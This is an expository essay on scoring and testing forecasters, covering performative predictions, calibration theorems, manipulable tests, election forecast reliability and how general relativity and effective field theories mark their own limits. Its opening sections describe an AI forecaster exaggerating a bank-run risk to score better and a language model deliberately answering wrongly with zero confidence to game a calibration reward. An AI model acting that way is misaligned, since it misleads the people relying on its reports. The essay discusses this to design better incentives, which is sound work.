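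*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consider the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for their reaction, announcing a 10% chance of a run leads to a 10% chance of a run. That forecast is honest and fairly harmless, and its expected Brier score is 0.09. Announcing 100% raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and improves the expected score to 0.054. The AI therefore gets its best score by exaggerating the risk, and the bank probably collapses as a result.

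Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper score, there are cases where forecasters who can influence the outcome score best by misreporting their beliefs. In their simulations with the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scores that bring the best report as close to honesty as they like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited, but this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and offers a simple class of scores for yes-or-no questions that avoids it.

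Sometimes no honest forecast is possible because announcing the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose that when the builders put the chance of a miss above 50%, the council sends a crew upstream with a spare gauge, and the model then predicts the river correctly. When they put it at 50% or less, the council sends nobody and the model misses. Any number they give will therefore be wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem with a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads to social distancing, and so to fewer cases.

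They recommend *conditional forecasts*, which are separate predictions for each possible response. The builders could give one probability of a miss if the crew goes and another if it stays at home. Both can be correct, whatever the council decides.

But the council can only check one of them, which gives the builders a new way to cheat. Suppose they believe that the chance of a miss is 90% without the crew and 40% with it. If they say so, the council will send the crew, and the builders can expect a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. If they falsely claim that the crew would make no difference, the council won't pay for it. Their 90% forecast then has an expected score of 0.09, and nobody tests the false claim. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't generally prevent this. One of their remedies is to base part of the forecaster's reward on how well things turn out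 for the decision-maker.

A crude way to fulfil a forecast of one's own failure is to fail on purpose. A language model rewarded only for judging its own answers accurately could give a wrong answer, report 0% confidence in it and get a perfect Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore gives the model one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the model has a probability p of being right and says so, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model should always try to answer correctly.

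With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier score having a maximum penalty, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. This explanation is incomplete because the weights also matter. If the Brier penalty counted double, a model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.42, or −0.12, and failing on purpose would again score higher. A town that rewards its engineers for accurate warnings should likewise ensure they earn more when the river model is right than when it is wrong.

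## What calibration shows and what it misses

A Brier score measures two abilities at once. The first is calibration, which means that days given a 20% chance of a miss have one about a fifth of the time. The second is telling risky days from safe ones. A forecaster can be excellent at calibration and still be hopeless at telling which days are risky, and people who boast about a forecasting record often mean only their calibration.

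### Keeping and plotting the record

To check calibration, the council records every forecast and its result, groups the forecasts by their stated probability, and counts how often the event happened in each group. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this with ten bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), plotting the frequency in each bin against the bin's midpoint. If the points lie roughly on the diagonal, the forecaster is calibrated. Points below the diagonal mean the event happened less often than the forecaster predicted.

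The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political pundits' forecasts and found that events happened much less often than the pundits predicted. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes his summary of ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but 15% of them happened. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but 12% of them happened.

Small bins need more caution. If an engineer gives a 60% chance of a miss on each of 25 days, and that is exactly the right chance, the number of misses will be from 10 to 20 in about 98% of such records. The plotted point could be anywhere from 40% to 80% by luck.

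### Two calibrated engineers

Suppose the river model misses badly on 20 days out of 100. Engineer A puts the chance of a bad miss at 20% every day. Engineer B puts it at 60% on 25 of the days and 6.7% on the other 75. The model misses badly on 15 of those 25 days and 5 of those 75, which match B's percentages, so both engineers are perfectly calibrated. But A's forecasts don't help the town work out which days to worry about.

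The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two abilities:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

This comes from grouping an engineer's days by forecast. If misses occurred with frequency o on the days with forecast f, the average squared error on those days is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaged over all the days, the first part is the *miscalibration* (meteorologists call it "reliability", although a high value is bad). The second part averages to b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)², where b is the overall frequency of misses. The term b(1 − b) is the *uncertainty*, which depends only on the river. The average of (o − b)² is the *resolution*, which is large when the frequency of misses differs a lot between the engineer's groups of days.

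| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.053 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.107 |

B's resolution is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.75 × (0.067 − 0.2)², which accounts for the whole difference between the scores. A uses only the base rate, so only B's predictions indicate when the model is more likely to fail.

A third engineer, C, picks out the same 25 days as B but exaggerates, saying 80% on those days and 2% on the rest. C is badly calibrated but still scores 0.118, much better than A. The town can repair C's forecasts by reading "80%" as "60%". As Zhu and Ebert note, such a correction can fix calibration but can't improve resolution, so nobody can turn A's forecasts into B's by adjusting the numbers.

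The town can make the repair during the year by replacing each forecast with the frequency of misses on the earlier days when the engineer gave that same forecast. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that this removes the whole penalty for miscalibration in the long run, however the river behaves. If a town has to choose between a calibrated engineer who knows nothing about the river and an overconfident one who knows it, it should hire the overconfident one and correct the forecasts.

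B's record supports B's error model but gives much less support to the river model's core claims. Someone who noticed that the misses come on warm spring days could match B's record with a thermometer, without knowing whether the equations are right about anything.

### Why a coherent forecaster can't predict lasting miscalibration

Builders can predict that their model will miss on 20% of days. But if they expect it to miss on 35% of the days when they say 20%, they should say 35% instead. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a formal version of this point for *coherent* Bayesians, meaning forecasters whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who update them by Bayes' rule as each day's results arrive.

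The theorem applies to any set of days chosen by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the day before, such as all days, days after a miss, or days with a forecast near 30%. The forecaster assigns a probability of 1 that, as the number of chosen days grows without limit, the frequency of the event on those days will approach the average forecast for them.

The proof treats each day's result minus its forecast as the winnings from a bet. The forecaster considers every bet fair, since otherwise the forecast would already be different. Over many fair bets, the average winnings per bet shrink to zero. In Dawid's simplest case, a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. To the forecaster, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. They must therefore put the probability of 80 or more days out of 100 being warmer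 than the named temperature at less than 1 in a billion, however often they have been wrong in that direction before.

Dawid found this result troubling. Forecasters are often badly calibrated, and no sensible one would be certain of doing better. He wanted to keep Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that, roughly, nobody should give a probability of zero to something that might well happen. He also noticed that forecasters who adjust after seeing a bad record are incoherent, because their original beliefs were supposed to include a response to every possible run of results. Dawid thought they should adjust anyway, and treat their own beliefs as tentatively as a computer program's output.

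Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, answered that nobody has the kind of beliefs the theorem assumes. To have them, a weather forecaster would need to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology, including when someone would publish it. Kadane thought the certainty would be reasonable for a person who did have such beliefs, since that person would in effect expect to eventually learn everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it also means that real builders can't cite it as a reason to trust their forecasts.

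Dawid had left open whether some set of beliefs might stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes's one-page note *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) showed that none could. For any forecaster, there is a possible world in which the real chance always differs from the stated one. It might be 80% whenever the forecaster says 30%. Mark Schervish went further and showed that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many possible sequences of results. Dawid answered that the sequences that defeat every computable system must still be rare in some sense, since any computable Bayesian gives them a total probability of zero.

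Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), used a different, topological notion of rarity. Imagine two players who take turns extending a record of snowy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, wants to prevent it. On each turn, the spoiler makes it snow when the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, until the forecaster is badly calibrated. The spoiler can do this however many good days the first player adds, so the forecaster never ends up calibrated. Sequences on which a forecaster is calibrated are therefore rare in the topological sense. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot concludes that the Bayesian account of rationality requires a kind of arrogance, because people must be certain they will succeed at tasks where failure is typical.

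A fair coin shows the weakness of this argument. Someone who says 50% before every toss is calibrated if the share of heads settles at a half. Belot's theorem implies that the share doesn't settle there in typical sequences, yet a fair coin has zero probability of producing such a sequence. "Typical" in this sense is therefore a poor guide to what to worry about. Belot acknowledges that the two notions of smallness can conflict, and that practical statisticians have no special problem here. *Pride and Probability* explains that other writers have long counted such results as a strength of Bayesianism.

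Belot's complaint is partly right. Every coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated, even one Kadane invented who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones. A framework's confidence in its own calibration is equally likely whether the framework is good or terrible, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

A false theory can also be perfectly calibrated. Dawid's example is a forecaster who believes that events occur independently, with a fixed but unknown chance each day. After r events in n days, this forecaster gives an event on the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2).

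Suppose an engineer uses this rule for the river model's misses, which in fact come in runs. The chance of a miss is 60% the day after a miss and 10% the day after a good prediction, or 20% overall. The engineer's forecasts will settle at about 20% and be calibrated, even though the theory behind them is wrong. The council can expose the error by checking only the days after a miss, when the model misses three times as often as the engineer predicts.

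That check works on an honest engineer, but one who knows how the council will check the record can pass without knowing anything about rivers. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple case, in which the test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. The ignorant forecaster starts at 50%, then says 100% whenever their forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events, and 0% whenever they add up to more. Each day, the gap between the two totals either stays the same or switches direction, so it is never more than a half. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the event's actual frequency.

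A proper calibration plot would show that this person is poorly calibrated, because no event would occur on many of the days they gave 100%. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can pass that test too, on any sequence of outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

They treat forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, nature can work out each forecast in advance and do the opposite, like Belot's spoiler. Randomising prevents this, because nature can't know which number will come up. To see that a suitable method exists, suppose nature had to reveal its plan first, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could then calculate the real chance each day, round it to the nearest available percentage, and be calibrated to within a small rounding error. A standard theorem about games in which one side's gain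 is the other's loss shows that the order of play makes no difference, provided both sides may randomise. So a single randomised method must exist that does as well without seeing nature's plan.

Checking extra subsets of days, such as those after a miss, doesn't stop such a forecaster. According to Foster and Vohra, later work by Vohra with Alvaro Sandroni and Rann Smorodinsky extends this result to any countable list of checks, even the list of all checks a computer could carry out. Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee that, at some distant date, the forecaster can look back and find the forecasts consistent with the results. That guarantee doesn't extend to forecasts still to come.

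The method doesn't guarantee the ignorant forecaster a good Brier score, because it gives them no resolution. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone.

### Can a better test catch an ignorant forecaster?

Sandroni proved in 2003 that designing a stricter test can't fully solve this problem. The proof covers any test that ends after a set number of days and gives a forecaster who knows the real probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. For any such test, someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject has a method that also gives at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens.

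Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests with no time limit, as long as the tester uses only the results so far and the forecasts actually made. They also found that the tester can avoid the problem by demanding the forecaster's whole theory at the start, including what it would predict after events that may never happen. Some tests that use these extra predictions pass informed experts and fail ignorant ones. So the river model's builders are easier to test if they hand over the complete error model, with the probability of a miss for every combination of rain, snow and temperature, instead of issuing one warning each evening.

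These theorems cover the worst case, in which the tester assumes nothing about the river and the forecaster has unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, devised by Vohra and Lance Fortnow, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Another test applies when people can learn about the process in a reasonable time. The forecaster has to name a date by which they will know enough to make sharp predictions about future frequencies, and an uninformed forecaster can't pass.

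Tests of a single forecaster also try to settle whether the forecaster knows the truth, which is more than most councils need to find out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that the impossibility disappears when the tester compares two experts and one of them is informed. Their test is closely related to the likelihood ratio. For engineer B against engineer A, over the 100 days, that ratio is:

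(0.6/0.2)¹⁵ × (0.4/0.8)¹⁰ × (0.067/0.2)⁵ × (0.933/0.8)⁷⁰

This comes to nearly 3 million in favour of B, although their calibration plots are equally good. The council could also use a method by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast the other made. On the days when B forecasts a 60% chance of a miss, A forecasts 20%. The model misses on 60% of those days, so A fails the test.

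Comparing forecasters also has a limit, because it can only identify the better of those compared. Foster and Vohra report that if neither forecaster knows the truth, both can independently produce false forecasts that pass a test designed to identify a forecaster who does.

### When misreporting improves calibration

Forecasters may be able to improve their calibration by hiding what they know. Suppose an engineer knows that the chance of a miss is 50% on each of 50 days of snowmelt and zero on each of the 50 summer days that follow. The engineer honestly forecasts 50% on each snowmelt day, but by bad luck the model misses on 30 of those days instead of 25. The calibration plot then shows a miss rate of 60% for the days forecast at 50%.

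The engineer can repair this by also saying 50% on the first ten summer days. That makes 30 misses in 60 days, which matches the forecast exactly. The calibration record improves, but the town spends ten safe days on alert and the Brier score worsens from 0.125 to 0.15.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examined the common measures of miscalibration and found none that combined resistance to such tricks with the other properties a good measure needs. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses a measure that scores forecasters by their worst result across all proper scoring rules. Although each rule rewards honesty on its own, scoring by the worst result does not. In some situations, a strategic forecaster can keep the total error below a fixed limit, while an honest forecaster's total error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the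 number of forecasts.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) solves the problem for forecasts made as a batch, with a simple measure under which forecasters always expect their best score from reporting what they believe. Its example is a doctor estimating the risk that tumours are cancerous, who under other measures has a reason to give patients false figures to look calibrated. Daily warnings are harder, because a forecaster can use each new forecast to compensate for earlier results, as the engineer did. For that case, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) requires honesty to be the best strategy however the events depend on one another, and defines weaker, approximate versions for independent events. A town that doesn't want to follow this research can score its engineers with the Brier rule and use the calibration plot only to see what kind of mistakes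 they make.

### How long it takes to find out

With forecasts as different as A's and B's, the council would need only about 20 days on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. Other subjects provide much less data. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how many elections a skilled forecaster would need to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who tosses a coin. It assumes that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent, and both assumptions make the task easier.

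| Share of winners the forecaster gets right | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight got three of the four winners right from 2008 to 2020, which would put it in the 75% row. Telling two good forecasters apart takes longer still. If a candidate's real chance is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of one who says 85%.

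Each election also produces results for 50 states and Washington, D.C., but the same polling error tends to affect many states at once. By the paper's formula, if errors in any two states have a correlation of 0.3, the 51 results contain about as much information on a forecaster's accuracy as three independent ones. Grimmer and colleagues also simulated elections in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. Using state-level Brier scores, it took 84 years to distinguish that model from *The Economist*'s, and 56 years to show that it was better than FiveThirtyEight's out-of-date forecast from 2016.

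Andrew Gelman, a statistician who works on *The Economist*'s forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that counting only wins and losses throws away most of the evidence. Forecasters also predict the margin, so a model that correctly predicted a clear Republican win in 1984 and a clear Democratic one in 1996 has more in its favor than two lucky guesses. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight added that a coin-tosser wouldn't know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut votes Democratic. The economist Rajiv Sethi suspected that anyone who bet on prediction markets by tossing coins would lose very large sums.

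Grimmer and colleagues answered that it would take even longer to beat a more sensible pundit, who knows which elections are obvious, than to beat the coin-tosser. Gelman agrees that nobody will ever have enough results to rank the reasonable models by accuracy alone, and says of claims to be the best that "there's just no way to know". Data can still eliminate the worst models. Some gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016, and her defeat was 50 times as likely under a model that gave her a 50% chance.

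In 2024 Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, put the two presidential candidates' chances at exactly 50–50. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) defends such forecasts by comparing them to a bookmaker's line on two evenly matched teams. The comparison is fair, but a single 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whoever wins. A forecast of the vote share is easier to prove wrong. One that year had Kamala Harris ahead by 49% to 48%, and a landslide for either side would have shown it to be badly wrong.

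More questions make it easier to tell whether one forecaster is better than another, though perhaps by less than people expect. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus, includes a case in which a real difference in skill reaches statistical significance less than half the time, even after 100 questions.

### Who chooses the questions

Forecasters can also make a record look better by adding easy questions. Suppose engineer A adds 100 dry summer days to the record and predicts a 0% chance of a miss on each, and the model never misses. A's average Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.08. The base rate over the 200 days is now 10%, so always saying 10% would score 0.09, and A appears to have a skill of 11% without having learned anything. Easy states such as Wyoming and Connecticut improve election forecasters' scores in the same way, so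 Morris suggested comparing the forecasters with someone who assumes that each state will vote roughly as it did last time.

Leaving out forecasts that nobody can settle can also distort a calibration record badly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. It might have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events an 80% chance each, the judges can settle only 70 of them, and 56 of those happened. The settled forecasts look perfectly calibrated, but the real figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The council should publish the number of unsettled forecasts next to the plot, and calculate the result twice, first as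 if all the unsettled events had happened and then as if none had.

Deleting forecasts is worse, because the forecaster already knows the results. An engineer who said 60% on 25 days, only ten of which were misses, has a frequency of 40% and looks overconfident. If the engineer removes eight of the false alarms, the record shows ten misses in 17 days, or 59%. Dawid had to exclude such selection from his theorem, because anyone who can choose days by their results can produce whatever frequency they like. The council could apply the same condition by having the engineers decide by the evening before whether a forecast will count, number it, and send a copy to the water authority, so that everyone can see if a number is missing.

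## Physical theories that mark their own limits

An engineer needs months of results to show that warnings about a river model are reliable, but physicists can sometimes predict a theory's failure from its equations alone, as they did with Fermi's theory of beta decay. The best-known case is general relativity, which people often say "predicts its own breakdown". The physicist Peter Bergmann said that a theory that can't avoid singularities "carries within itself the seeds of its own destruction", a remark Romero (2012) uses as an epigraph in *Adversus singularitates*.

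Roughly, a singularity is where the equations stop giving sensible answers. The saying combines a theorem about singularities with an interpretation of that theorem, and only the theorem is beyond dispute.

### What Penrose proved

In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated that a perfectly round ball of matter could collapse without limit under its own gravity. Real stars aren't perfectly round, so physicists could hope that in a real collapse the matter would miss the centre and fly out again. Roger Penrose ended that hope in 1965 with a theorem that needs no symmetry. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sets out its three assumptions, which in plain words are:

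1. Gravity never pushes neighbouring light rays apart. In Einstein's theory, this holds as long as light rays never meet negative energy.
2. Space is infinite, and its state at one moment determines everything that happens before and after.
3. Somewhere there is a *trapped surface*, a closed surface where gravity is so strong that a flash of light shrinks even when it sets off outwards.

At least one light ray from the trapped surface therefore has a path that stops after a finite length and cannot be continued.

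The proof starts with the shrinking flash. Let θ be the rate at which its area changes, as a fraction of the area it has left, and let λ measure length along the rays. The first assumption gives:

dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2

A flash that has started to shrink therefore shrinks faster and faster, and neighbouring rays must cross by the time λ reaches 2/|θ₀|, where θ₀ is the starting rate. If the flash initially loses 1% of its area per kilometre, the rays cross within 200 kilometres, provided they extend that far.

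Once rays cross, they leave the outer edge of the region that signals from the trapped surface can reach. If every ray reached its crossing point, the whole edge would be finite and closed, like the surface of a ball. But under the second assumption, the edge, traced back to a single moment, would cover all of an infinite space. A finite, closed edge can't cover an infinite space, so at least one ray must stop before its crossing point.

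In 1970 Stephen Hawking and Penrose proved a related theorem in which the path that stops may belong to a freely falling object instead of a light ray.

Neither theorem implies that density, curvature or anything else becomes infinite. Penrose's theorem doesn't locate the end of the path, and it doesn't prove that a black hole forms. Proving that requires a further assumption, called cosmic censorship, that a horizon always hides the singularity from distant observers.

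Romero's 2026 paper collects examples of writers who read much more into these results. The philosopher Quentin Smith expected a "chaotic outpouring" from the singularity at the start of the universe, and the philosopher and theologian William Lane Craig suggested that it is equivalent to nothing. Romero thinks they have mistaken a gap in a description for a thing. In his view, Penrose proved that certain models of spacetime are incomplete, and an incomplete model can't emit particles.

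That seems right, and Romero reports that many philosophers and physicists now agree, but his arguments for it are uneven. In 2012 he offered a short proof in formal logic that general relativity can't contain an object with no properties at all, but someone can believe in singularities without believing that singularities have no properties. The 2026 paper compares Penrose's theorem with Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent system of axioms of the usual kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. Gödel's proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Romero first writes that Penrose's theorem involves no self-reference, but a section later he says it has a "geometric form of self-reference". The first statement is better because the theorem is about light rays and holds in any theory of curved spacetime that meets its assumptions.

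### From a path that stops to a theory that fails

Penrose's conclusion describes what happens in certain spacetimes that general relativity allows, so it takes another premise to conclude that the theory is wrong or that singularities are a failure of it. Someone could accept the theory and also accept that time runs out for anyone whose path ends at a singularity. The philosopher John Earman takes roughly this view and treats singularities as predictions that physicists can learn from.

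One candidate standard is that a theory should cover the whole history of everything in it. Azhar and Namjoo (2021), in *Spacetime singularities and a novel formulation of indeterminism*, build this into the definition of determinism. Since Laplace, philosophers have usually called a theory deterministic if the state of a system at one time allows only one future. Azhar and Namjoo say that a theory can also fail to be deterministic by giving no account of a future state, or an incoherent one. General relativity gives no account when an astronaut's path stops, because it doesn't describe any future state for the astronaut after that point.

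Incoherence can be a conflict with the theory's own requirements or with what physicists believe on other grounds. In one unusual spacetime, the curvature can oscillate without ever settling, which conflicts with the theory's requirement that spacetime be smooth. In a simple black hole, the curvature grows without limit towards the centre. The theory gives a definite value at every point on the way in, but physicists stop believing the values once they get large enough.

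Earman argued that a singularity isn't a place in spacetime, so it can't be a place where the theory leaves something undetermined. He admitted that this gives determinism's victory a "Pyrrhic flavor". The two sides agree about the equations and about which paths stop, so no observation could settle which definition is better. But the classification shows how much of the supposed breakdown comes from outside the theory, since general relativity sets no upper limit on curvature.

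Physicists have a more concrete reason for distrusting large curvatures, which Crowther and De Haro (2021), in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, think philosophers have neglected. Einstein's equations follow from a formula that contains the curvature R. No known principle forbids further terms, so the full formula might be:

R + αℓ²R² + …

Here ℓ is a very short length and α is a dimensionless number of order one. The second term is αℓ²R times the first, so it is negligible while the curvature R is small but becomes larger than the first once R exceeds about 1/ℓ².

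If ℓ is the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the correction is roughly one part in 10⁷⁶ at the edge of a black hole with the mass of the sun. It becomes as large as Einstein's term only within about 10⁻²² metres of the centre. Anyone who trusts the equations closer in is assuming that all the extra terms are exactly zero.

This is a good argument, but it applies only where the curvature grows without limit, and Penrose's theorem doesn't show that it does. The saying about general relativity therefore also assumes that the extra terms exist and that, in realistic cases, the paths that stop run into unlimited curvature.

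### Where the failure would be

Weatherall takes "break down" to mean that a theory no longer represents some region adequately, although it may do so everywhere else. Users could then exclude that region and still trust the theory outside it. They would usually exclude the highest energies, but the energy of matter can't mark the region in a black hole, because the equations for a black hole describe empty space. Weatherall proposes large curvature as the best available substitute for high energy.

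Even this boundary doesn't cover every failure, since some completely flat spacetimes contain paths that stop. Most physicists would dismiss these spacetimes as unrealistic. Weatherall is willing to accept that, but warns that nobody has defined "realistic" precisely.

In general relativity's standard solution for a rotating black hole, the interior contains a surface called a Cauchy horizon. Spacetime can continue beyond this surface, but no amount of information about the past determines how. The curvature near the surface is finite, so a rule against trusting the theory where curvature is large would not cover this failure.

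Penrose conjectured that the problem disappears in realistic cases. Light or gravitational waves falling into the black hole would reach higher and higher frequencies near the horizon and make the curvature there grow without limit. In 2017 Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk showed that, if the outside of the black hole is stable, spacetime still extends continuously across the horizon after a small disturbance, so one version of the conjecture is false. Weatherall replies that a continuous spacetime can have infinite curvature, and that Dafermos and Luk expect it in this case. If they are right, a single warning about curvature would cover both kinds of failure, at least for black holes like these.

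### Support, limit or signpost

Physicists disagree about what to do with singularities. Many hope that a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, will remove them. Crowther and De Haro found four attitudes in the physics literature.

| Attitude to a singularity | Example | Is it a reason to look for quantum gravity? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing kinds of physics can remove it | Adding small extra dimensions removes the singularity from some black holes | No |
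| Quantum gravity will remove it | The universe bounced and did not begin at a point | Yes |
| It should stay | Without singularities, physicists couldn't rule out objects with negative mass, and empty space would be unstable | No |
| It doesn't matter | General relativity is only an approximation, so its behaviour in such places is of no interest | No |

Crowther and De Haro don't choose between these attitudes, and they point out that a person can reasonably take different ones towards different singularities.

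A breakdown of general relativity could hardly support the theory's core claims, even if its defenders expected it, because it would mean that Einstein's equations are false in the region where it occurs. Physicists often compare such a breakdown with that of the classical theory of electricity and magnetism, which implied that an electron should spiral into the nucleus of its atom. Physicists took the stability of atoms as a failure of the classical theory, and nobody credits it with predicting quantum mechanics.

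Penrose's theorem did lead to ordinary support for general relativity. It showed that the unlimited collapse in Oppenheimer and Snyder's calculation didn't require the matter to be perfectly spherical, which made black holes much easier to believe in. Astronomers have since found many, but that is a successful prediction about collapsing matter, not about where the theory fails.

The forecast is a useful but crude guide to the theory's limits. It gives physicists reason to distrust the theory somewhere inside a black hole, but they can't use it to work out how wrong the theory will be. They also can't work out where the theory starts to fail unless they add the argument about extra terms.

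The singularities in general relativity have so far served mainly as a guide in the search for quantum gravity. Crowther (2025), in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, notes that most new theories in physics began with an observation that the old ones couldn't explain, whereas the motives for seeking quantum gravity are mainly theoretical. One motive is to remove singularities, which Crowther treats as a helpful principle rather than a strict requirement, because quantum gravity needn't remove every singularity.

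Fermi's theory of beta decay produced infinities at high energies, which physicists took as a guide to a better theory without them. String theorists often argue that the similar infinities in attempts to treat gravity as a quantum field call for a similar replacement.

The guide becomes less useful when physicists choose between candidate theories. Crowther thinks that meeting a requirement such as removing the singularity counts in a theory's favour even if its builders aimed for it, although it may count for more if they didn't expect it. But if the builders of every candidate design it to remove the singularity, physicists can't use that success to tell which candidate is right.

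### Theories that estimate what they leave out

A predicted limit may be correct but useless. Crowther and De Haro mention that the quantum theory of light and electrons appears to break down at about 10²⁸⁶ electronvolts. Physicists mostly ignore this limit because a broader theory takes over at around 10¹¹ electronvolts.

A limit is much more useful if it comes with an estimate of the errors below it. In an *effective field theory*, physicists write the result they want as a series:

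X = X₀(c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …)

X₀ is the typical size of the quantity, and Q is the particles' momentum divided by the *breakdown scale*, the momentum at which physics the theory leaves out becomes important. Physicists expect the coefficients, the c's, to be around 1. They calculate the first few terms and drop the rest, so their error should be roughly the size of the first term they dropped.

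In one theory of the forces between protons and neutrons, the breakdown scale is about 600 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for both momentum and energy). For particles with a momentum of 200 MeV, Q is 200/600, or 1/3. If the calculation stops after the Q² term, the first omitted term is about (1/3)³, or 4%. If the coefficient c in every omitted term were exactly 1, those terms would add up to 5.6%.

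| Momentum | Q | First term omitted after Q² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MeV | 0.17 | 0.5% |
| 200 MeV | 0.33 | 4% |
| 300 MeV | 0.50 | 13% |
| 400 MeV | 0.67 | 30% |
| 600 MeV | 1.00 | 100% |

This error model predicts the size of the error at every momentum, so physicists can test it well below 600 MeV.

### Do the error bars hold the next result?

Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, turned the rule of thumb into probabilities. They assumed that the unknown c's come from the same distribution as the known ones, so the known ones indicate how big the next might be. If Q is 0.33 and the three known c's all equal 1, one version of their method gives a 68% chance that the first omitted term is within 3.3% and a 95% chance that it is within 6.1%. With only one known c, the 95% range widens to 320%, because one value gives little information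 about the spread of the others.

They applied this to calculations by Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner of how readily neutrons and protons scatter off one another. The results are areas in millibarns. Each calculation includes one more correction than the one before. The figures below are for a momentum of 212 MeV.

| Calculation | Result | 68% range for the error | Change in the next calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
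| First | 84.8 | ±17 | −9.7 |
| Second | 75.1 | ±3.8 | +3.2 |
| Third | 78.3 | ±1.2 | −0.8 |
| Fourth | 77.5 | ±0.4 | +0.5 |

Three of the four changes are inside their 68% ranges, about as many as expected. In the published figures for all four energies in the study, 12 of the 16 changes are inside their ranges, compared with an expected 11 or so.

Furnstahl and colleagues repeated the check at every level of confidence. Over part of the range, the intervals contained the next result slightly more often than they should have, so they were probably somewhat too wide. A higher breakdown scale would have narrowed them, and scales of about 660 or 780 MeV fitted best, depending on the assumptions made about the coefficients c. But with so few results, nearly every scale they tried was compatible with the data at the 95% level.

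The check can fail, so it is better than Roxanne's record of her fuel gauge. But it compares each approximation with the next one rather than with an experiment, so a series that settled quickly on the wrong answer would pass.

Physicists can infer the breakdown scale from the same series, because only the right scale keeps the c's all about the same size. If each correction at 200 MeV is a third of the one before, the scale is 600 MeV. Assuming 1,200 MeV would give a Q of 1/6 and c's of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Assuming 300 MeV would give c's of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

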